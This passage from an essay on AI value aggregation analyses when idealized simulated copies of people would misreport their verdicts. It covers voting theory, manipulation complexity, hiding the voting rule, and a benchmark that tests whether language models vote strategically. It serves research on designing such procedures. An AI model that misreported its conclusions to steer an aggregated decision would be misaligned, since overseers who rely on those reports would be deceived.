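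When six jurors must all agree to convict, small departures from the theory have large effects. If jurors vote guilty 48% of the time on evidence of innocence instead of the predicted 65%, and always vote guilty on evidence of guilt, the share of innocent defendants convicted falls from 19% to about 7%. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier experiments, also found strategic voting, though generally less than the theory predicts. Idealized copies would presumably follow the theory more closely, so their better reasoning could lead them to convict more innocent people under unanimity than the participants in these experiments did.

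### When misreporting helps the group

Strategic voting need not hurt a group whose members all want the same thing. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that when sincere voting would make such a group more likely to be right than its members, some equilibrium does so too. The combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right must be an equilibrium, because if one member could improve on it by changing strategy alone, the change would help everyone and the combination would not have been the best. It must also do at least as well as sincere voting. The three jurors can get the best result if one of them always votes guilty, which raises the share of correct verdicts from 66% to 70%.

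This does not ensure that the group will find a good equilibrium. If all three jurors always vote to acquit, none of them can change the result alone, and half the verdicts are wrong. Han and colleagues therefore considered equilibria in which no group of voters can gain more than a vanishing amount by changing their votes together. They proved that as the electorate grows, every such equilibrium almost certainly leads to the decision that most voters would favour if they knew the truth.

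Another version of the epidemic example shows how misreporting can help. Suppose 80% of voters receive an alarming signal if the risk is high and 60% if it is low, and the prior chance of high risk is 40%. All voters want restrictions only if the risk is high, and consider the two mistakes equally bad. If a large electorate votes by its signals, the restrictions always pass, because most voters receive an alarming signal either way. If people vote as they would when deciding alone, the restrictions always fail, because an alarming signal raises the chance of high risk only to 47%. But if each voter with an alarming signal votes for the restrictions with 70% probability and everyone else votes against, support is about 56% when the risk is high and 42% when it is low. A large electorate then almost always decides correctly.

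The theorem also allows for some voters who want restrictions whatever the risk and others who never want them, as long as neither group can decide the vote alone. Its other assumptions are harder for a designer to accept: there are only two options, voters know how reliable the signals are, and nobody can discuss their signal before voting.

A designer who only wants a good decision may welcome this kind of misreporting, but one who also wants to learn what the copies believe may not, because 42% support for restrictions would not show that 60% of voters received an alarming signal.

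### Sharing the evidence

This misreporting stops when the jurors share all their evidence before they vote. All three then see the same three pieces of evidence and reach the same conclusion, so they have no reason to vote against it. They convict whenever at least two pieces point to guilt, even though conviction still requires unanimity, and their verdicts are right 78% of the time. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium for jurors who can communicate, or who face a mistrial if they disagree. When jurors vote sincerely under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

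Copies that know everything the AI knows would have little evidence left to share, though some of it might be hard to put into words. Ruth's copy, for example, may have a sense of what losing a home to a flood is like that other copies could not get from a description.

Talking is an unreliable way to share evidence if the jurors' aims differ even slightly. Suppose a majority of three jurors can convict. Two would convict if guilt were at least 60% likely, but the third, who has evidence of guilt, would insist on 80%. If the strict juror admits to this evidence, the other two will convict even when their own evidence is split, although all the evidence together makes guilt only 70% likely. If the strict juror claims to have evidence of innocence, the other two will convict only when both have evidence of guilt. Guilt is then 93% likely given all three jurors' real evidence, so by lying the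 strict juror gets convictions exactly when their 80% standard is met.

The designer can prevent this lie by giving every copy the others' evidence directly, instead of relying on them to describe it. If a copy then changes its mind, the others had evidence that it lacked. If no copy does, private evidence is no longer a reason to misreport, and any remaining disagreement must come from the copies' aims or from how they interpret the evidence.

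### Caring about the decision more than the reasons

Copies that interpret the same evidence differently can also have a reason to misreport. Suppose three copies agree that the town should build a sea wall only if a serious flood is likely and a wall would stop it:

| Copy | Is a serious flood likely? | Would a wall stop it? | Should the town build a wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
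| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Under *conclusion-based voting*, the copies vote only on the final question, and the town does not build the wall. Under *premise-based voting*, they vote on the first two questions, and the town draws the conclusion that follows. A majority accepts each premise, so the town builds the wall, even though two of the three copies think it shouldn't.

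Under premise-based voting, the second copy can stop the wall by saying that a flood is unlikely, although it believes one is likely. The third could do the same by denying that a wall would work. Each has a reason to misreport even without selfish aims or secret evidence, because it thinks the others have misjudged one of the questions.

Christian List and Franz Dietrich analysed such cases in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), distinguishing people who care only about the conclusion from people who also want the group to accept the right reasons. Premise-based voting gives only the second kind an incentive to report honestly. If the second copy cares about reasons, it will not want the town to deny a danger the copy considers real. For people who care only about the conclusion, Dietrich and List proved that the two procedures lead to the same decision in equilibrium. In the example,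 the copies that oppose the wall can reject both premises, so the town does not build it.

Even if the decision is the same, the false votes change the record. The town's official view is now that no serious flood is likely, although two of the three copies expect one. If the town later uses that record to decide whether it needs an evacuation plan, people could die because of the misreport. A copy that expected the AI to reuse the group's judgments would therefore have a strong reason to care about the premises, much stronger than that of a copy the town consulted only once, about one wall.

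The town could avoid the problem by voting only on conclusions, but it would then have no agreed reasons to explain its decision or guide the next one. Dietrich and List also proved an impossibility theorem, similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, for judgments on logically connected questions, so no arrangement of the questions removes the problem in general.

A designer could find out which kind of copy it had by running the same copy twice from the same saved state. In one run, the decision would depend on the answers about the premises, and in the other, only on the answer about the conclusion. If the copy's answer about the likelihood of a flood changed between runs, the copy was choosing that answer to influence the decision.

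### Scruples about lying

A copy with a reason to misreport may still refuse because it values honesty. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that measured ordinary people's reluctance to lie. In a typical experiment, participants roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting higher numbers. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the group's reports with what honest people would report on average.

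The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 means a group earned what honest reports would have earned and 1 means everyone claimed the highest payment, the average was 0.234. As Abeler and colleagues put it, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes made almost no difference, though the most anyone could gain was $50. People who reported repeatedly claimed somewhat less, rather than learning to lie more.

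New experiments with more than 1,600 people investigated the reasons. When the chance of drawing a winning ball rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed a win rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim was less suspicious. People exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true draw. The explanations that fitted all the results combined a desire to be honest with a desire to be seen as honest.

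These findings are hard to reconcile with Puppe and Rollmann's averaging experiment, in which people rarely voted honestly when honesty was not the equilibrium strategy. A likely explanation is that people who report a die roll are stating a fact, whereas people who vote for a budget feel they are making a move in a game. If so, the designer's wording could matter a great deal. A copy might give a false number when asked what it wants to submit, but refuse to give one when asked what it has concluded. Researchers could test this by repeating the averaging experiment using both questions.

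Idealization could strengthen a person's scruples about lying, since many people who lie wish they did so less, and CEV takes such wishes into account. The desire to be seen as honest is a less dependable deterrent. A copy that casts a secret ballot and then stops running has no reputation to protect, but one that knows the designer can inspect its reasoning might still care what the designer finds.

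More reflection could also weaken scruples about lying, especially when the stakes are high. Suppose a copy is willing to lie to save more than one life on average, and believes its report has a one-in-a-million chance of changing a decision on which eight billion lives depend. It would then expect a useful misreport to save 8,000 lives on average, so its objection to lying would have little effect. Experiments with stakes of up to $50 are no guide to such a choice.

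The copy might reply that others can use the same argument to defend the opposite cause, so all of them should follow a policy of honesty. That reply appeals most to copies that would do well if everyone were honest. The average flood budget is 3.67 million if every copy is honest and 3.33 million if every copy exaggerates. The copies that want 2 and 3 million prefer the lower figure, so they would accept the policy only if they valued honesty for its own sake or because they thought it fair.

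Differences in scruples among copies can distort a decision more than a complete lack of scruples. If the copies that want 2 and 3 million always tell the truth but the copy that wants 6 million does not, the budget rises to 5 million, further from the honest average than if all three had exaggerated. The designer would therefore need to know how much scruples differ among copies, which an average from die-rolling experiments cannot show. The best evidence would come from comparing individual copies' verdicts with their reports at increasingly high stakes. But anyone who could read the verdicts reliably enough for that comparison could pool them directly, without asking for reports.

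## How much a reasoner must know to gain by misreporting

A copy willing to lie still has to find a lie that helps. It may need to know how the others will report and which pooling rule applies, and it has to work out how each possible report would affect the pooled verdict. The less it needs to know, the less a designer can achieve by shielding it from that information.

### How often a misreport pays

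The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a misreport pays at some profile. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, estimated how common such profiles are under eight voting rules. In one of his three sets of simulated elections, the voters were Americans who had rated politicians from 0 to 100 in surveys between 1968 and 2008. The table shows how often some group of voters could have got a winner they all preferred by voting insincerely together:

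| Rule | Three candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places | 3% | 22% |
| Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad | 28% | 57% |
| Most first places wins | 29% | 70% |
| Borda count | 55% | 92% |
| Highest total score wins | 59% | 93% |

The group usually needed little skill to find a lie that worked. In 97% of the vulnerable elections, it only had to rank its preferred candidate first and the candidate who would have won under honest voting last. Under instant runoff, this was enough in only 60% of the vulnerable elections.

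In a big electorate, such a group must be large. Slinko and White cite results for elections in which every ranking is equally likely. With *n* voters, a group needs some multiple of √*n* members to have a real chance of changing the result, and the chance that any voter can do it alone shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. For eight billion copies, √*n* is about 90,000. A single voter has a much better chance on a committee. With four voters and three options, Holliday and Pacuit found that at least one voter could gain by misreporting alone under a Borda count in 25% of profiles.

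Rarity offers no protection when the rule averages numbers, because nearly every copy can then gain by exaggerating.

Mathematicians have also proved limits on how rare the opportunities can be. Their theorems use a number ε, the share of profiles at which someone would have to change the winner to make the rule strategy-proof. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, showed that a random misreport by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of succeeding under any three-option rule that is far from being dictatorial or limited to two outcomes. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered four or more options under rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that last condition. They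 proved that with *n* voters and *k* options, the share of profiles that reward a misreport is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶)

With five voters, three options and ε = 0.1, this bound is only about one in 10¹⁸⁰. The original theorem already guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 7,776, which is a far larger share. The new bound becomes useful as the electorate grows. With 1,000 voters, a single profile is one in 10⁷⁷⁸ of the total, while the new bound is about one in 10³³⁴. Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that opportunities to gain by misreporting cannot vanish exponentially fast, not to produce a realistic figure. Green-Armytage's simulations are a better guide to how often these opportunities occur.

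### Working out what to report

In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested a different defence, that a voter might be unable to calculate which misreport would help. For many rules the calculation turned out to be easy. *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, by Elkind and Erdélyi, describes Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's method. The voter gives first place to the option they want to elect, then fills each remaining place with any option that would still trail it.

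The third copy in the Borda example could have found its misreport this way. The other two copies give A six points, B four, C two and D none. Putting B first raises B to seven. A cannot go second, because it would reach eight, but C can, because it would reach only four. A cannot go third either, because it would tie with B at seven, so D goes third and A goes last. The resulting report, B, C, D, A, makes B win.

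The same method works for minimax and for every rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. It fails for instant runoff, where finding a successful misreport is *NP-hard*. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

NP-hardness does not protect against a reasoner with unlimited time. Six options have only 720 rankings, and a copy can try each in turn. Twenty options have about 2.4 billion billion rankings, which is too many for Ruth to try but not for the simulated person in Christiano's 2012 proposal, who has enormous resources. In HCH, Hugh could give each ranking to a different copy of himself.

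Even a reasoner with limited computing power may gain by misreporting, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Mossel and Rácz considered a very crude method, which takes a random voter in a random profile and shuffles four adjacent options in that voter's ranking. The chance that this helps the voter shrinks only polynomially as voters and options are added, so they conclude that computational difficulty cannot completely hide opportunities for manipulation.

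### Not knowing the other reports

A copy cannot work out what the others have written just by thinking longer, but Ruth's copy could have had reason to misreport without knowing exactly how the other four had split. Suppose someone tells it only that the park will win if it writes "library". The park is its last choice, so writing "clinic" cannot make the result worse and may make it better. Slinko and White call this kind of misreport an escape.

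It would not be enough for the copy to learn only that the park is ahead among the other four slips. Those slips might be two for the park and two for the library, with the park ahead on the tie-break. The library would then win if the copy wrote "library", and the park would win if it wrote "clinic".

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) studies when a voter can find a misreport that might help and cannot hurt. A voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no such misreport under a Borda count, or under any rule that elects the option that beats every other head to head whenever there is one. Under most rules, knowing which option leads before voting does not help, but under most rules that award points by place, knowing the scores does. Under a Borda count, finding such a misreport becomes NP-hard when the voter knows all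 but up to four of the comparisons between options in each of the other ballots.

Conitzer and colleagues call limiting voters' information a promising way to prevent strategic voting, but *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* reports that voters with limited information can generally still manipulate. It identifies a few rules that are immune to manipulation when voters have only one kind of information, such as the winner's name, though it treats these as exceptions.

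The promise also depends on the voter being cautious. A copy that aims for the best average result does not need a guarantee. Suppose Ruth's copy values the library at 100, the clinic at 90 and the park at 0. It knows that two of the other slips are for the park and that the remaining two are either both for the clinic or both for the library. If they are for the clinic, writing "clinic" is worth 90 and writing "library" is worth nothing. If they are for the library, writing "library" is worth 100 and writing "clinic" is worth nothing. The copy does better on average by misreporting if it thinks there is at least a 53% chance that the two slips are for the clinic.

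Under averaging, a reasoner needs even less knowledge to gain by misreporting, because knowing the rule and the scale is enough. Suppose the copy that wants to spend 6 million on flood defences doesn't know what the other two will report, and considers every amount from 0 to 10 million equally likely for each. On average they will report 5 million each, so the copy should report 8 million to bring the expected budget to 6 million. This slightly reduces the average distance between the budget and the copy's ideal, from about 1.24 million to 1.11 million.

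Voters who know everyone's preferences may still not know how many people will join them in misreporting. In an example from Slinko and White, 94 voters use a Borda count, and honest ballots give A 96 points, B 99 and C 87. Seventeen voters rank A first, B second and C last. Each of them who ranks C above B instead shifts one point from B to C. If between four and eight do this, A wins. If ten or more do it, their last choice, C, wins.

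Idealized copies can reduce this danger by choosing at random whether to switch. Seventeen copies with the same verdict and the same information could all reach the same decision, and if all of them switch, C wins. If each instead switches with a probability of 35%, there is about an 80% chance that between four and eight will switch, and only about a 4% chance that ten or more will. The copies need to know the scores and how many others share their ranking, but they don't need to communicate.

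### Networks that learned to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much partial information helps a voter who cares about average results. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote under eight rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's scores for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the election, then chose a ranking to submit. They trained each network to pick the ranking that would have served the voter best, then measured how much more the voter gained, on average, from the network's ranking than from an honest one.

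The elections were generated in three ways. In two of them, large enough networks learned to gain by misreporting under all eight voting rules when given only the winner of each head-to-head matchup between candidates. Also giving them the exact margins helped little, except under the Borda count and a rule that falls back on it. In the third, where voters prefer candidates closer to them on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting under minimax or two other rules.

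The Borda count was easy to exploit. Instant runoff resisted most networks, although a fully informed voter could gain a good deal under it. A network told only who would win if everyone voted honestly still got 30% to 40% of the fully informed voter's gain. That kind of hint would be enough for Ruth's copy.

An idealized copy with the same information should do at least as well as the best network, because it could make the same choices or calculate better ones. The networks may have done badly under instant runoff because they had too little information or because the rule was hard to learn. If the difficulty was in learning the rule, the idealized copy could do much better, but a lack of information would hold it back too. However, Holliday and colleagues let only one voter manipulate at a time, so the networks never had to predict how other strategic voters would behave.

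### Not knowing the rule

The networks always knew the voting rule, but Elkind and Erdélyi study voters who know only that it is one of several, such as graduate students who rank job candidates without knowing how the hiring committee will use their rankings. The voter wants a ballot that elects a particular candidate whichever rule applies. The place-by-place method still works for any list of rules that it can handle one at a time, because the voter only has to check that each other candidate would trail the preferred one under every rule. Elkind and Erdélyi found two rules that are easy to exploit separately but NP-hard to exploit together, though they had to invent artificial rules to do it.

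Sometimes no ballot succeeds under every rule, but a copy may settle for one that succeeds under some. Suppose the third copy in the Borda example thinks the town might instead choose the option ranked first on the most ballots. Under that rule, A wins whatever the third copy reports, because the other two copies put A first. The third copy therefore loses nothing by reporting B, C, D, A, which makes B win if the rule is a Borda count.

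In the flood budget example, some copies can still gain by misreporting when the rule is hidden. Suppose the copies that want 2, 3 and 6 million know one another's ideals and think the average and the median are equally likely to be used. As before, the copy that wants 6 can safely report 10, because this raises the average toward 6 and leaves the median at 3. The copy that wants 2 can safely report 0, because this lowers the average toward 2 and also leaves the median at 3.

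The copy that wants 3 does best by reporting honestly if it wants to minimize the budget's average distance from 3. By reporting anything lower, it loses more under the median than it gains under the average. If it wanted to minimize the average squared distance, which gives large misses disproportionate weight, it would report 2.8.

When the copy in the middle is honest, the reports are 0, 3 and 10. If the rule is the average, the town spends 4.33 million, compared with 3.67 million if every copy is honest and 3.33 million if every copy knows the rule. Hiding the rule moves the budget further from the honest average because it stops the copy in the middle from misreporting but not the other two.

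The two outer copies would exaggerate however unlikely they thought the average was, unless they were also unsure of the other reports. The table shows the best report for the copy that wants 6 million. "Unknown" again means that it considers every amount from 0 to 10 million equally likely for each of the other two:

| Rule | Other reports | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 and 3 | 10 |
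| Average | Unknown | 8 |
| Average or median, equally likely | 2 and 3 | 10 |
| Average or median, equally likely | Unknown | 6 |

In the last row, the copy might have the middle report, and exaggerating would then push the budget past its ideal. It still does best to report honestly as long as it gives the median rule at least a 20% chance. But hiding both the rule and the reports does not make every copy honest. In the same position, the copy that wants 2 million would do best to report 0, because an ideal so close to the end of the scale is less likely to be the middle one.

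### Whether ignorance can last

A designer who relies on the last row of the table has to keep the copy that uncertain, but the copy can infer something about the rule from the ballot. A request for a complete ranking suggests that the rule uses more than first choices, and a request for a number rules out a Borda count. A number could go into either an average or a median, so the format leaves open the important question of which one the rule uses.

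Hiding the rule may itself reveal which rule it is. A designer who uses the median has little reason to hide it, since knowing the rule would not help anyone misreport. Suppose designers choose the average and the median equally often, but hide the average nine times out of ten and the median one time in ten. A copy that finds the rule hidden should conclude there is a 90% chance that it is the average. The copy that wants 6 million would then report about 7.3 million, even without knowing the other reports. Designers could prevent this inference by hiding every rule, including those that are safe to announce.

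The copy can also think about who would build such a procedure, and it may know what the designers have published, which rules they admire and what they fear. If it can predict its neighbours' verdicts as well as the AI can, hiding their reports from it achieves nothing. Arbital's condition that the copies know everything the AI knows would rule out shielding.

The designer could relax the condition and give the copies only the knowledge that bears on their verdicts. Ruth's copy has to know about clinics, libraries and parks, but it can judge which is best for the town without knowing how the town breaks ties. Leaving out this kind of knowledge seems a small departure from the aim of knowing more.

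A false belief is harder to reconcile with that aim. If a copy wrongly thinks a random ballot will decide the matter, the designer has to keep a reasoner built to find errors from discovering this one. The designer could steer the copy away from certain questions or weaken its ability to judge evidence, but would then have less reason to trust its verdict about the library.

One kind of ignorance can remain however long the copies think. For example, the designer could collect the reports and then toss a coin to choose between the average and the median. The copies could know this procedure and still be unable to predict the coin. But if they also knew the other reports, they would be in the situation shown in the third row of the table, where the copy that wants 6 million still reports 10.

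### Language models as test subjects

Experiments with language models could show whether capable reasoners find misreports that benefit them, and whether they can work out a hidden rule. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of the first ability that consists of 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules that include the Borda count and instant runoff. The model receives a ranking to treat as its own preferences, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-break. The researchers know which ballots would help the model because a program has tried every possible one.

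In half of the elections, the model cannot gain by misreporting. These elections are a check for models that depart from their assigned ranking for no good reason. The model also votes in each election under four sets of instructions, which tell it to vote sincerely, get the best winner it can, remember that honest voting matters, or act as an expert on voting.

The paper presents the design and some baselines, which show how much knowledge helps a voter, but no results from language models. In elections where a voter can gain by misreporting, a random ballot improves the result 22% of the time. It also often makes the result worse, so the winner rises by an average of only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 places for the best possible ballot.

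A model that did well on this test would show that a reasoner far short of an idealized person can find profitable misreports when it has all the facts. Failure would be weaker evidence about idealized copies, because a copy could check every possible ballot, and there are never more than 120. The test also would not show whether a copy would want to misreport, since the model's preferences come from its instructions and it has no verdict of its own to misreport. Researchers could adapt the test to the problem of shielding by withholding the rule and asking the model both to vote and to guess which rule applies.
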